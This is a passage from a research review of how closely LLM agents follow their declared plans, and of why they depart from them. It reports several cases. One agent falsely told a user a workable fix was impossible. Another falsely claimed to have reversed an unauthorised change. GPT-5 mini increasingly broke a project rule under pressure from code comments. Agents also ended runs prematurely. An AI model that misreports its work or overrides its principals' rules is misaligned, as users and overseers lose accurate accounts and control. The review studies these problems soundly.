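The WebArena figures are also inconsistent. In their discussion, the researchers give a share of 65.6–69.1% and an average plan length of 3.3 to 3.8 steps, and they attribute the high share to the short plans. In their table, the share is 42.2–67.9% and the average length is 5.1 to 6.7 steps, which is about as long as on Mind2Web and SWE-bench, or longer. WebArena also has the highest shares when only plans of four or five steps are compared. The table has the more detailed figures, and if it is right, short plans can't explain the high share. The tasks may have been easier to foresee, or the matching rules for WebArena may have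 been more lenient.

### How well people agree with the verifier

Two people independently read 100 of the ALFWorld runs and judged whether each had kept its plan's structure. They agreed on 71. Cohen's kappa adjusts for lucky guesses, and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.35 between the two people, 0.31 between the verifier and one of them, and 0.34 between the verifier and the other.

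Oota and colleagues point out that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That is a fair defence of the verifier, but it also means that nobody in the study could reliably tell whether an agent had followed its plan. People who looked at the same plans and logs gave different answers for 29 runs in 100. A figure such as 24% comes from one strict rule, and another reasonable rule could give a noticeably different figure for the same runs. Kappa doesn't show whether the verifier is too strict or too lenient, so it can't be used to correct the figure.

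The uncertainty is probably greater for code. In ALFWorld, an action such as "take mug 1 from countertop 2" nearly repeats the wording of the plan. In a coding task, deciding which of several search commands fulfils the step "locate the function raising the error" takes more interpretation. The researchers did this check only on household tasks.

In the table, comparisons within a benchmark are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the same rule applies throughout each benchmark. However, if the verifier sometimes misses a genuine match, long plans would fail more often even if agents followed them just as well, because a longer plan gives the verifier more chances to miss one. Such misses are unlikely to explain all of the fall from about 40% to about 10% on ALFWorld, because the fall is so large.

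### Keeping the order and completing the steps

An agent can fail the verifier's test after carrying out nearly the whole plan, so Oota and colleagues also measured completion, the share of planned steps that an agent finished within its budget. These figures appear to come from their third arrangement, in which the harness gives the agent the parts of the plan in order, and therefore from different runs than those in the previous table. Each range covers the three models on ALFWorld.

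| Kind of plan | Steps planned per task | Steps completed per task | Share of steps completed | Runs that completed every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 3.8–4.1 | 3.8–4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Predefined | 5.9–6.2 | 5.1–5.8 | 86–93% | 54–73% |
| Hierarchical | 10.5–13.2 | 8.2–11.0 | 79–85% | 30–41% |

The table leaves out search plans because their count seems to cover whole alternative plans, not steps. The perfect score for sequential plans may overstate how closely agents followed them, since an agent that can rewrite its remaining steps can drop the ones it won't complete.

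In the hierarchical row, which is the most informative, agents completed about four-fifths of the steps but finished the whole plan in only 30–41% of runs. A developer could reasonably say that the same agent does most of what it planned or that it usually fails to finish its plan. The first description is more useful if the steps are separate improvements, and the second if skipping a step, such as a database backup, makes the remaining steps dangerous.

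The researchers count these runs as following the plan's order because the harness handed out the steps in order, whatever the agent did with them. The gap between order and completion was very large on SWE-bench. With predefined plans, DeepSeek planned 4.8 steps per issue and completed 1.4, and it finished the whole plan on 1% of issues. It still fixed about 37% of the issues. The prompt told the agent to treat each step as a hint and ignore it if the code needed something else, so an agent might have made the entire repair during an early step and had nothing left to do in the later ones. Low completion can therefore mean that the agent gave up, reached its step limit or had already finished the job.

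### A language model as the judge

Rules that match steps to actions work poorly when one action serves two steps or when the agent has revised the plan for a good reason. A language model can read the whole record and account for both cases. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, built a set of language-model judges to do this. GPA stands for goal, plan and action, and each judge evaluates a different relation between them. One checks whether the plan suits the goal, and another checks whether the actions follow the plan. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by faithfully following a plan that doesn't solve the user's problem.

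Their judge for plan adherence compares the agent's actions with each step of the original or revised plan. An agent that found the fault in session.ts, revised its plan and followed the new version would therefore get credit under this judge but not under Oota and colleagues' verifier.

Jia and colleagues tested the judges, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, on recordings in which experts had already marked the errors. In 117 of these recordings, a manager agent and a search agent worked together on research questions, and the experts had marked 570 errors. Human annotators decided which part of the framework each error concerned, linking 126 (22%) to a failure to follow the plan and only 31 (about 5%) to the quality of the plan.

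The experts rated about three-quarters of the adherence errors as high-impact, compared with just under half of all the errors. This doesn't show that departures from the plan are usually harmful, because the experts were marking errors and so were less likely to include a departure that did no harm or improved the result.

On the half of the recordings set aside for testing, the adherence judge caught 58 of the 65 errors linked to it. Only 52% of its flags matched an error the experts had marked, but the researchers found that the experts had missed some real errors, so the share of correct flags is probably higher. The judge is better suited to finding places for a person to check than to counting departures.

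When the judge and human annotators scored whole runs for adherence, kappa was 0.77 on the test half, more than twice the agreement in the ALFWorld check. The two figures measure agreement on different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that a language model is the better judge. Rating how well a run followed its plan on a four-point scale may be easier than deciding whether it kept every step.

The study didn't measure how closely coding agents follow their own plans. It also included 31 recordings of an agent fixing SWE-bench issues, but that agent didn't write an explicit plan, so Jia and colleagues left out the plan judges because there was nothing to compare its actions with.

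### Why the rates can't be averaged

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted failures in 1,642 runs of systems in which several agents work together, mostly using OpenAI's o1 model to label them. A mismatch between reasoning and action made up 13.2% of the failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same classification and defines this mismatch as a case in which the agent's "stated reasoning contradicts its actions". It lists the same 13.2%, along with other percentages from the earlier work, so that figure shouldn't count as a second measurement.

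An agent can write this kind of reasoning in a sentence immediately before it acts, whereas it may have written its plan twenty actions earlier. Suppose the agent fixing the login bug reaches the step of writing a new test, reasons that the cause is already obvious, and edits auth.ts instead. Its action matches its reasoning but not its plan. An agent can therefore drift gradually from its plan even if its reasoning always matches its next action.

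The 12–68% of runs that kept their plan, the 22% of errors linked to adherence and the 13.2% of failures can't be combined into one estimate of how often agents do something other than they said. The first figure measures success and the other two measure failure. Inverting the first would fix that mismatch, but a share of errors still can't be converted into a share of runs. Suppose ten runs have five errors each, and one error in each run is a departure from the plan. Departures make up 20% of the errors, but every run contains one. If the same ten departures had all happened in two of the runs, they would still make up 20% of the errors, but the other eight runs would have kept to their plans.

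The studies also judge agents by different standards. Oota and colleagues use the plan as first written, Jia and colleagues accept a revised plan, and Cemri and colleagues use the agent's reasoning, which may not contain a plan. The login agent that openly revises its plan and fixes session.ts would fail by the first standard and pass by the other two.

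## Why do agents depart from their plans?

The login agent that fixes session.ts departs from its plan because of something it found in the code. Another agent might leave the same plan out of habit, or because its context no longer contains the step it had reached. These departures can look alike in the log, but the right response depends on the cause. Repeating the plan may help an agent that has lost it, but would hinder one that has found a good reason to change it.

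Few researchers have tested the causes directly. Liu and colleagues offer several possible causes as speculation, including the model's training, a crowded context and a bias towards short-term reward, but their experiments with altered plans do provide evidence about training.

### Habits from training

A model may learn a usual way of fixing bugs in training and keep to it even when the prompt asks for something else. Liu and colleagues observed these defaults by removing the plan and leaving only the request to resolve the issue. In most runs, Devstral-small still navigated the code, reproduced the issue, patched it and validated the patch, with some other activity in between. GPT-5 mini followed part of that sequence, often without reproducing the issue. The two DeepSeek models mostly just read the code and patched it. They also tended to skip reproduction when the plan asked for it,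 so at least some of their departures look like a return to their default.

The reordered plan is a harder test because it puts patching before reproduction, which goes against the agents' habit. In the table of average scores, the number before the slash is again for runs that fixed the bug, and the number after it is for runs that didn't.

| Model | Phase compliance, reordered plan | Order compliance, reordered plan |
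|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 / 0.37 | 0.61 / 0.35 |
| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.71 |

Devstral-small covered nearly all the phases but kept reproducing the bug before patching it, which reverses the standard order. Swapping those two phases gives an order compliance of 0.75, the model's average on the bugs it fixed. When the prompt gave the standard order and repeated it every five steps, its order compliance was 0.99 on the bugs it fixed and 0.97 on the others.

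The other rows are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading to patching, as the new plan specified, but it also does that without a plan. The scoring may also have penalised agents for following the plan. The labelling program counts a new test as reproduction if it comes before the first edit to the application's code, and as validation if it comes later. If the researchers kept that rule here, an agent that followed the reordered plan perfectly would get no credit for reproduction and could score at most 0.75 on both measures. This doesn't affect the conclusion about Devstral-small, since its high phase score shows that it reproduced bugs and its order score shows that it did so too early.

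A plan in the prompt can partly override an agent's habits. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left out only the reproduction phase than when they had no plan.

These experiments are evidence that agents have default workflows which compete with the prompt. It is natural to infer that the defaults come from training, but nobody retrained a model to check. Devstral-small may also have ignored the new order because the old one is better. Most programmers would want to see a test fail before changing the code, and Liu and colleagues conclude that agents put effective workflows ahead of the prescribed order. A plan that improves on an agent's default workflow would help show whether the agent departs from plans out of habit or because its own workflow is better. The plan with added runs of the project's existing tests is close to such a plan, and DeepSeek-V3,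 which seldom runs those tests unprompted, covered fewer than 60% of its phases.

### Plans that fade as the context grows

Liu and colleagues suspect that the long output of those existing tests drew DeepSeek-V3's attention away from the rest of the plan. More generally, a plan at the start of a session competes for the model's attention with every file, error message and piece of reasoning that follows. The model can still read the plan, but the plan may have less influence on the next action. The researchers checked this directly only by repeating the plan during the run, which raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three models.

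Most of the other evidence is about standing rules rather than plans. A rule such as "never use bullet points" applies throughout a session, so researchers can check it repeatedly, whereas a step in a plan is over once the agent has done it.

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran scripted debugging sessions in which the model read a file of eight formatting rules near the start. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the incident number another rule required. Two other models showed a similar split between bans and requirements, while Gemma 4 31B kept nearly all the rules throughout. Failures rose with the amount of text in the context, and the number of turns made almost no difference once the analysis controlled for context length.

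If agents follow plans the way they follow formatting rules, they will keep carrying out the listed steps but forget limits such as "change nothing outside auth.ts". This is a guess, and it fits poorly with the bug-fixing results, where the most common departure was leaving out a required step.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents doing actual coding work keep following a rule when comments in the code argue against it. Each agent completed 12 tasks in a row with the rule in its AGENTS.md file. In one version, the rule told the agent to save time by relying on a stored login check, and the comments urged it to check again before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini did not deliberately break the rule in any run on the first task, but by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never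 broke this rule, and neither did Grok Code Fast 1, except in one run where it broke the rule every time.

By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini had encountered more comments telling it to break the rule, so forgetting may not fully explain its result. Saebo and colleagues found that such pressure raised violations much more consistently than the number of steps did, though they acknowledge that their causal analysis is limited. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also drifted mainly towards security and privacy rather than away from them. Forgetting alone wouldn't favour one direction, so preferences from training probably contributed to the drift.

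*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) describes a decline in performance as requirements are added, not as time passes, so it isn't further evidence of fading. Agents built the same web service under a growing number of requirements, such as a particular database or a layered code structure. Among the more capable combinations of model and harness, the average share of checks passed fell by 30 percentage points between the loosest and strictest versions. Most of that fall came from code that didn't work. Counting rule violations as failures barely changed the result. They explained only 1% of the failed runs of one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, and none of another's. The agents mostly tried to follow the requirements but got the code wrong, which is a different problem from abandoning a plan.

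### Decisions lost in a summary

Compaction, in which a harness replaces older messages with a summary, may remove the plan from the context entirely. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems now trigger compaction routinely and well before the context is full. *AutoCompact* (2026) points out that a trigger based on length alone can interrupt a stage of work while the agent still needs the evidence from it.

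Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, tested this on a real loss of direction from a recorded session. The agent was Qwen3.8-27B, running in a harness called Pi. The user, played by another model, had complained that text copied from Pi's window contained stray line breaks and spaces. After a long investigation, the agent found that an extension could intercept Pi's copy function and clean the text, and it decided to write one. Its context was compacted before it had written any of the extension. The agent then built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that it was impossible to hook into the copy function.

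The researchers repeatedly restarted the session from just before compaction. Without compaction, the agent carried out its decision in all 15 runs. With Pi's standard summary, it did so in 13 of 35 runs. The researchers' own method, which keeps the agent's visible messages word for word and a short record of each tool call, raised that to 24 of 35. GPT-6.1 Terra, a stronger model, took over the session at the same point and carried out the decision in none of 20 runs with the standard summary.

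The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which Pi doesn't show to the model that writes the summary. In 26 of the 35 summaries from the Qwen runs, the model wrote explicitly that the approach was impossible. Surprisingly, the summary's assessment of the approach had no clear link to whether Qwen kept its direction. Six of the 15 agents that ran without compaction raised the same kinds of doubt and resolved them, usually within a step or two. After compaction, the agent could raise the doubt again without seeing its earlier answer. Woolford and Suzuki describe the result, in terms close to Bratman's, as "reconsideration without new reason".

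This is the most direct experiment on how an agent loses a settled intention, but it covers only one session, which the researchers chose because the agent had departed from its intention. The 13 in 35 figure therefore doesn't show how often summaries cause agents in general to depart from their plans. The summariser should also be more likely to preserve a plan that the agent has shown to the user, since it can at least read that plan.

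A readable instruction can still be lost when a session is summarized. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports that violations across seven models rose from 0% to 30% when sessions containing an explicit rule were compressed into very short summaries. A separate check on five of the models found no violations when the summary kept the rule.

Coding agents have the advantage that their finished work stays in the files. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports that compaction harms coding tasks less at later stages, while search tasks become harder, and suggests that the difference depends on where the agent's progress is stored. That would help explain the Pi case, in which the agent had made its decision but nothing on disk reflected it. A plan is probably most vulnerable after the agent settles on it and before the first edit.

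### Handovers and vague steps

Under Pi's instructions for compaction, the model writes a summary that "another LLM will use to continue the work", so compaction is in effect a handover. Some systems include a handover by design, in which one model call writes the plan and a separate loop carries it out. The executor then lacks any information the planner had but didn't write down.

Oota and colleagues used the same model for planning and execution, so a difference in ability can't explain the steps their agents missed. In one of their examples, the agent skips two parts of its plan and carries on with later ones. They attribute such departures to the executor reacting to whatever it has just observed. Their alternative, in which the harness hands out the steps, shows that a looser handover makes departures possible, but it doesn't show why the agent makes them.

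A vague step may lead an agent to depart from its plan because it leaves more for the executor to work out. "Fix the login bug" allows many actions that "change the expiry check in auth.ts" would rule out. The closest evidence comes from web browsing. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed only 38.5% of high-level plans that people had written for them, which the paper attributes to difficulty turning abstract goals into concrete actions. But 34% of the agents' actions had no effect on the page, and some agents kept repeating the same action. Agents that make these errors would struggle with a precise plan too. For coding agents, this explanation is plausible but largely untested.

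### Pressure to appear finished

An agent can end its run at any point by not requesting another action. If training rewards results that look complete, a model might learn to stop before the last checks. There is good evidence that agents stop early. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists premature termination as a type of agent failure, and Dente and colleagues had to add a stopping rule to one of their harnesses to keep agents from halting too soon. Neither example shows that such training is the cause. An agent may also stop because it has run out of steps, lost part of the plan or wrongly judged the work complete.

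False claims of success seem to be clearer evidence of a motive to deceive, though they don't prove one. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects incidents, including one in which an agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised change when it had not. To call such a claim deceptive, a developer would also need evidence that the agent made it despite having information that showed it was false.

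In the Pi session, the agent falsely told its user that a workable approach was impossible, but its recorded reasoning shows that it had reached the same wrong conclusion itself. In a privacy version of Saebo and colleagues' experiment, Grok Code Fast 1 broke its rule but openly told the user that it was exporting records "without anonymization". A departure alone is therefore no evidence of deception, since an agent can depart by mistake, or knowingly and in the open.

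### When leaving the plan is right

Sometimes the agent departs because the plan is wrong. A file may not exist, a test may fail for an unexpected reason, or an assumption may prove false. To allow for this, *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) doesn't count a plan's difference from the reference path as an error if the alternative is workable and meets the task's constraints.

That rule suits a benchmark in which nobody has agreed to a particular path. When a user is relying on the plan, a stricter rule makes sense. A departure is justified if the agent has learned something the plan's author didn't know, that information makes the planned step impossible, pointless or harmful, and the new action still serves the user's request within the limits the user set. If the new action would exceed those limits, the agent should stop and ask.

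Liu and colleagues found a recurring case in which agents did worse by following the plan. The standard plan told them to write a test that reproduced the bug. Some wrote a faulty test, then kept revising their patches to try to make it pass. Without a plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug.

In the login example, suppose sessions expire an hour early and the agent writes a test that confuses two time zones. It fixes auth.ts correctly, but the test still fails. An agent that assumes the test is right will keep changing correct code until the test passes. Examining the failure more closely would show that the test is wrong, which nobody knew when the plan was written. The agent should correct the test, or drop it and say so.

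The Pi session is an example of the opposite mistake. The agent found a way to do what the user asked, then gave it up without learning anything new that counted against it. Its reason, that the approach was impossible, was false and contradicted its own earlier work. A reviewer should therefore check the log for new information that would justify the change, and not rely on the agent's explanation.

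The table applies the test to these and some other cases.

| Departure | What the agent learned after the plan | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes session.ts instead of auth.ts | The bug is in session.ts | Yes, but it should ask first if the user allowed edits only in auth.ts |
| Drops a faulty reproducing test | The test fails on correct code | Yes |
| Abandons the copy-function fix after compaction | Nothing that counts against it | No |
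| Renames functions in another file | Nothing that the task requires | No |
| Breaks a project rule because of a comment in the code | Someone has objected to the rule | Not without asking |

The last row is the most debatable, because a careful programmer wouldn't ignore the comments in Saebo and colleagues' experiment that cited auditors and legal risk. But a comment of unknown origin doesn't give the agent permission to override the project's owner, so the sensible response is to raise the conflict before acting.

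Whether information counts as new depends on who wrote the plan. Whoever writes a standard workflow hasn't seen the bug, so the bug report can justify skipping a phase, as GPT-5 mini tended to do when the report made the fault obvious. If an agent wrote its own plan after reading the report, the report can't justify a later departure from that plan.

User complaints suggest that unwanted departures from a plan are much more common than following one too rigidly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 11.5% of the user reports it analysed described an agent leaving the expected course or an agreed plan, while 0.5% described one failing to adapt when circumstances changed. The true gap may be smaller, because users can easily see that an agent has ignored a plan, but when it follows a bad plan to the end, they may just see code that doesn't work and blame something else.

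A good result doesn't prove that a departure from the plan was justified. Liu and colleagues warn that some of the agents that skipped the reproducing test and still fixed the bug may have seen the fix during training. Such an agent would have produced the right patch without finding any reason to skip the test. If it also skipped the test on an unfamiliar bug, it could produce a wrong patch and have no test to reveal the error.

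## Does following the plan make the result correct?

An agent can carry out every step of its plan and still submit the wrong code. A bug in OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up messy data, shows how. OpenRefine imports tables from TSV files, which separate values with tabs, and CSV files, which usually separate them with commas. Users can choose to keep the spaces around each value, but the TSV import removed them anyway. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) includes this bug in a benchmark of 163 tasks from real Python and Java projects.

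Suppose an agent writes the following plan. The bug is real, but the plan is invented.

1. Find where the importer sets its whitespace options.
2. Write a test that imports a TSV file with spaces around the values, and confirm that it fails.
3. Turn off automatic trimming in both the TSV and CSV parsers.
4. Run the test again, and add a second one with a larger TSV file.

The agent does all of this, and both tests pass. The run contains navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in that order, so it would get the maximum plan compliance score of 1. The patch is still wrong, because the fix has to leave CSV imports unchanged, a requirement that isn't explicit in the bug report. The developers' fix changes two settings for TSV files only.

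For a followed plan to produce correct code, several things have to be true:

- The agent has understood the request. Here it missed the limit on CSV files.
- The plan's assumptions about the code are true. If OpenRefine removed the spaces at some later stage, changing the parser would achieve nothing.
- The steps are sufficient. A plan to keep only the spaces before each value would leave half the bug in place.
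- The agent does each step well. It could open the right file and change the wrong setting.
- The final check can detect a failure. Both tests above import TSV files, so neither can reveal a problem with CSV files.

Code that satisfies the first four conditions is correct whether or not anyone tests it. Testing is still useful because those conditions often fail, and a good test gives the agent a chance to notice. Plan compliance does not measure any of the five conditions.

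### Where agents go wrong

Zhou and colleagues ran three coding tools, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with six models each, and gave every combination two attempts at each task. On average, the agents solved 31.5% of the tasks. For each failure, a judge model compared the run with a reference list of requirements and a reference plan, and marked the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. The ranges below show shares of all runs across the 18 combinations.

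| Stage of the first error | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Understanding the requirements | 24.5–46.0% |
| Planning the change | 5.5–17.8% |
| Writing the code | 7.4–37.4% |

Misunderstanding the requirements was the largest problem for most combinations. An agent that has missed a requirement gains little from following its plan more closely, since the plan will usually have the same gap. However, the method is weighted towards early-stage failures, because it counts a run with both a missed requirement and a bad plan only as a requirements failure. The researchers also used the developers' finished patches to write the reference requirements, so some requirements may have been hard to infer from the issue and the code alone.

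Agents with similar success rates can fail in different ways. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model, Codex solved 40.5% of tasks and Claude Code solved 39.3%. But Claude Code failed on requirements in 40.5% of runs and on the code in 7.4%, while Codex failed on requirements in 26.4% and on the code in 23.9%.

An agent can follow a sensible plan and still produce a wrong result if the plan rests on a false assumption. The workflow "find, reproduce, patch, validate", for example, assumes that there is a bug. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tests agents on 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified that the developers' patches have already fixed, so the right response is to leave the code alone. An agent that completed the patch step anyway would change working code. One of the study's prompts therefore tells the agent to reproduce the issue first and then either fix it or abstain. This plan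 is better because it lets the agent leave the code unchanged if there is no bug.

The final check can also be too weak, which affects both the agents and the research on them. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) cites earlier findings that a patch can pass permissive tests without doing what the developer intended. Most of the coding studies below count an issue as solved if the patch passes hidden tests, so their success rates probably include some patches that a careful reviewer would reject.

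### Compliance and success in the same runs

If following the plan helps, solved issues should tend to have higher compliance scores than unsolved ones. Liu and colleagues compared the two groups under the standard four-phase plan. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if compliance and success were unrelated.

| Model | Issues solved | Compliance when solved | Compliance when unsolved | p-value |
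|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.285 |

Compliance was significantly higher on solved issues than on failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar gap, but it could easily be chance. GPT-5 mini had slightly higher compliance on the issues it failed, which could also be chance.

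Even the clearest result, Devstral-small's, is a difference of only 0.02 between averages, though the low p-value means it is unlikely to be luck. DeepSeek-R1's result is less secure, because across four separate tests there is about a 12% chance that at least one p-value would be as low as 0.032 by luck alone. Runs that break down early could also create a link between following the plan and getting a correct result, because they usually both score low and fail.

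Task difficulty can distort the comparison further. For example, a hypothetical agent attempts 200 issues and mostly follows its plan on the hard ones.

| Issues (invented counts) | Solved when it followed the plan | Solved when it departed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Runs that followed the plan had a success rate 10 points higher than runs that didn't, on both easy and hard issues. When easy and hard issues are combined, the runs that followed the plan have a success rate 20 points lower, because most of them were on hard issues.

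Issue difficulty can also make following the plan correlate with success when following it has no effect. Suppose an agent solves 80% of easy issues and 30% of hard ones whether or not it follows its plan, but follows the plan on 80 of 100 easy issues and only 20 of 100 hard ones. It would then solve 70% of the issues where it followed the plan and 40% of the rest.

Liu and colleagues explain GPT-5 mini's result much like the first example, by saying that the model follows the plan more closely on harder problems. Their breakdown by difficulty only partly supports this. On hard issues, GPT-5 mini's compliance was higher when it succeeded (0.83 against 0.68), but on easy and medium issues, compliance was still higher when the model failed. Three levels of difficulty may be too coarse to separate the issues that this model finds hard. The model may also write extra tests after running into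 difficulty, which would raise its compliance. The hard group is also small, with only 45 of the benchmark's 500 issues estimated to take more than an hour to repair.

### What happens when the plan changes

Testing every version of the plan on the same issues avoids much of this problem, because the mix of easy and hard issues stays the same. The table shows how success changed, relative to the standard plan, for three of the study's four models.

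| Change to the plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Small fall | Small fall | Substantial fall |
| No reproduction phase | Notable fall | Notable fall | Fall |
| No validation phase | Large fall | Smaller fall than without reproduction | Slight fall |
| Existing tests added at start and end | Minimal fall | Minimal fall | Larger fall |
| Summary of changes added | Little change | Little change | Little change |
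| Patching before reproduction | Moderate fall | Moderate fall | Little change |

Removing the standard plan lowered success for every model. The two DeepSeek models lost the most, even though they had followed the plan less closely than Devstral-small did. Without it, they often stopped after reading and patching. A plan can apparently keep an agent working on the problem even when the agent skips some of the steps. A model's compliance score is therefore a poor predictor of how much the model needs the plan.

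Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan can do more harm than no plan. The results for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small support this. Both solved only slightly fewer issues with no plan, but notably fewer when the plan left out only reproduction. They were also less likely to write a reproducing test under that plan, possibly because they treated the omission as a sign that the test was unwanted. The results for DeepSeek-V3 support the conclusion less well, because its performance fell more with no plan than with a plan that lacked validation, a phase it often skips anyway.

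Adding a sensible phase to the plan can also lower an agent's success rate. With an added phase for running the project's existing tests before changing the code, DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer issues, perhaps because the long test output distracted it from the bug. The success rates of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran the tests unprompted, barely changed. Adding a summary of the changes after the repair did not cause a similar drop.

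DeepSeek-R1 is missing from the table because its results are hard to interpret. Its success fell sharply under several of the changed plans, but many of those runs failed because of the malformed tool calls that also lowered its compliance scores. These calls affected 413 issues when the plan merely ended with a summary, more than when it lacked reproduction. A closing summary has almost nothing to do with fixing a bug, so the drops in success are weak evidence about which phases matter, though they do show that a seemingly harmless change to a prompt can disrupt a model's tool use.

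DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 issues when the plan put patching before reproduction and 191 with the standard plan, but the difference appears to be chance. On the issues where three runs of the standard plan had all given the same result, the gain disappeared. The success rate on those issues was 38.3% with the standard plan and 38% with the reordered one.

### Issues that agents solved only without a plan

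Without a plan, every model also solved some issues that it had failed to solve with one. Many of these successes had to be luck, because results vary so much between runs. Liu and colleagues therefore counted again, keeping only the issues that the agent had failed to solve in all three runs with the standard plan.

| Model | Solved without a plan but not with it | Left after repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
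| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 4 |
| Devstral-small | 28 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 7 |

The total falls from 96 to 31. The researchers read these runs and found that the common cause was faulty reproduction tests, which the agents wrote under the standard plan and skipped without it. These tests rejected good patches, whereas the OpenRefine tests accepted a bad one. A plan that relies on a test can therefore make things worse if the agent can't write that test correctly.

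Even 31 may be too many. The agents had three runs with the standard plan but only one without it, so an issue that an agent solves only occasionally could still be counted in the final column by luck. After the same filtering, the plan without a validation phase produced 32 newly solved issues, even though the agents still validated their patches in those runs. Liu and colleagues attribute those 32 to remaining randomness, which could also account for many of the 31. The runs they read make the wrong-test explanation believable for particular issues, but the count is weak evidence of how often the plan itself does harm.

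They conclude that strict compliance with the plan is "neither necessary nor always beneficial", and suggest using compliance as a signal of how a run is going rather than maximising it.

### A written plan compared with no plan

The standard plan comes from people who know how developers fix bugs, but a declared plan comes from the same model that will do the work. It may therefore add little that the model couldn't have worked out along the way. Oota and colleagues tested this by running the ReAct loop with and without a declared plan. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, first without the plan and then with it.

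| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 → 48.0 | 53.5 → 54.0 | 11.2 → 15.3 |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 → 3.8 | 4.2 → 3.6 | 5.1 → 4.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 → 36.0 | 17.9 → 22.3 | 12.7 → 12.6 |
| WebArena | 45.5 → 47.2 | 33.2 → 33.8 | 31.8 → 30.4 |

The plan raised the success rate in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in six. The average gain was less than one percentage point. The largest gain, for Qwen on SWE-bench, was only slightly bigger than the usual variation between that model's runs without a plan. Adding a plan to the context without ensuring that the agent follows it therefore achieves very little. These agents often failed to carry out their plans, so the results don't show how much a plan helps when an agent follows it.

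In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested planning under more favorable conditions. Their harness asked the model for a plan at the start, repeated the current version on every turn, and let the model update it. They then switched this feature off and changed nothing else. They ran the comparison on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

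| Model | SWE-bench Verified, without → with plan | Terminal-Bench, without → with plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6 → 25.2 | 9.0 → 13.5 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6 → 44.0 | 28.1 → 28.1 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8 → 65.8 | 46.1 → 44.9 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0 → 68.6 | 39.3 → 37.1 |

The smallest model nearly doubled its success rate on SWE-bench, the only statistically significant change in the table. The other three did about the same or slightly worse. Of the two strongest models, one solved one fewer task on Terminal-Bench and the other solved two fewer.

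Without the plan, 69% of the smallest model's SWE-bench runs ended before the agent had edited any file, compared with 28% with it. Much of the plan's benefit may therefore have come from keeping the agent going, which a simple reminder that the job was unfinished might also have done. The study didn't test such a reminder, so we can't separate the effect of the plan's content from its effect on persistence. For the two strongest models, the plan mostly reduced repeated checking after the edit, which saved money without improving the result.

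Newer commercial models show no clear benefit either. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which gives agents long tasks that build on their earlier code, compared a prompt to plan before coding with a prompt to just solve the task. Planning first brought no consistent gain in solve rate for GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. These comparisons all use benchmarks. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) says the "most pressing open question" is whether plan files affect outcomes in ordinary software projects. It proposes comparing changes made with and without a plan file by how quickly developers merge them and how often they later undo them.

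### Plan quality and success

To test whether only good plans help, Oota and colleagues had a language model rate plans for the household tasks in ALFWorld from 0 to 3. They gave the model the goal, the available tools and the plan, but no record of what happened afterwards. The ratings were based on whether the plan covered the goal, used suitable tools, put clear steps in a sensible order and avoided unnecessary work.

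The ratings barely predicted success. The researchers report 20 correlations between the two, covering two models and several ways of planning. The largest is 0.181, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and it accounts for about 3% of the variation in success. Eleven of the 20 are slightly negative.

How the agent used its plan seems to have mattered more. DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 in both arrangements, but the agent solved 48% of tasks when the harness provided the plan as text and 64% when the harness ran it step by step with revisions.

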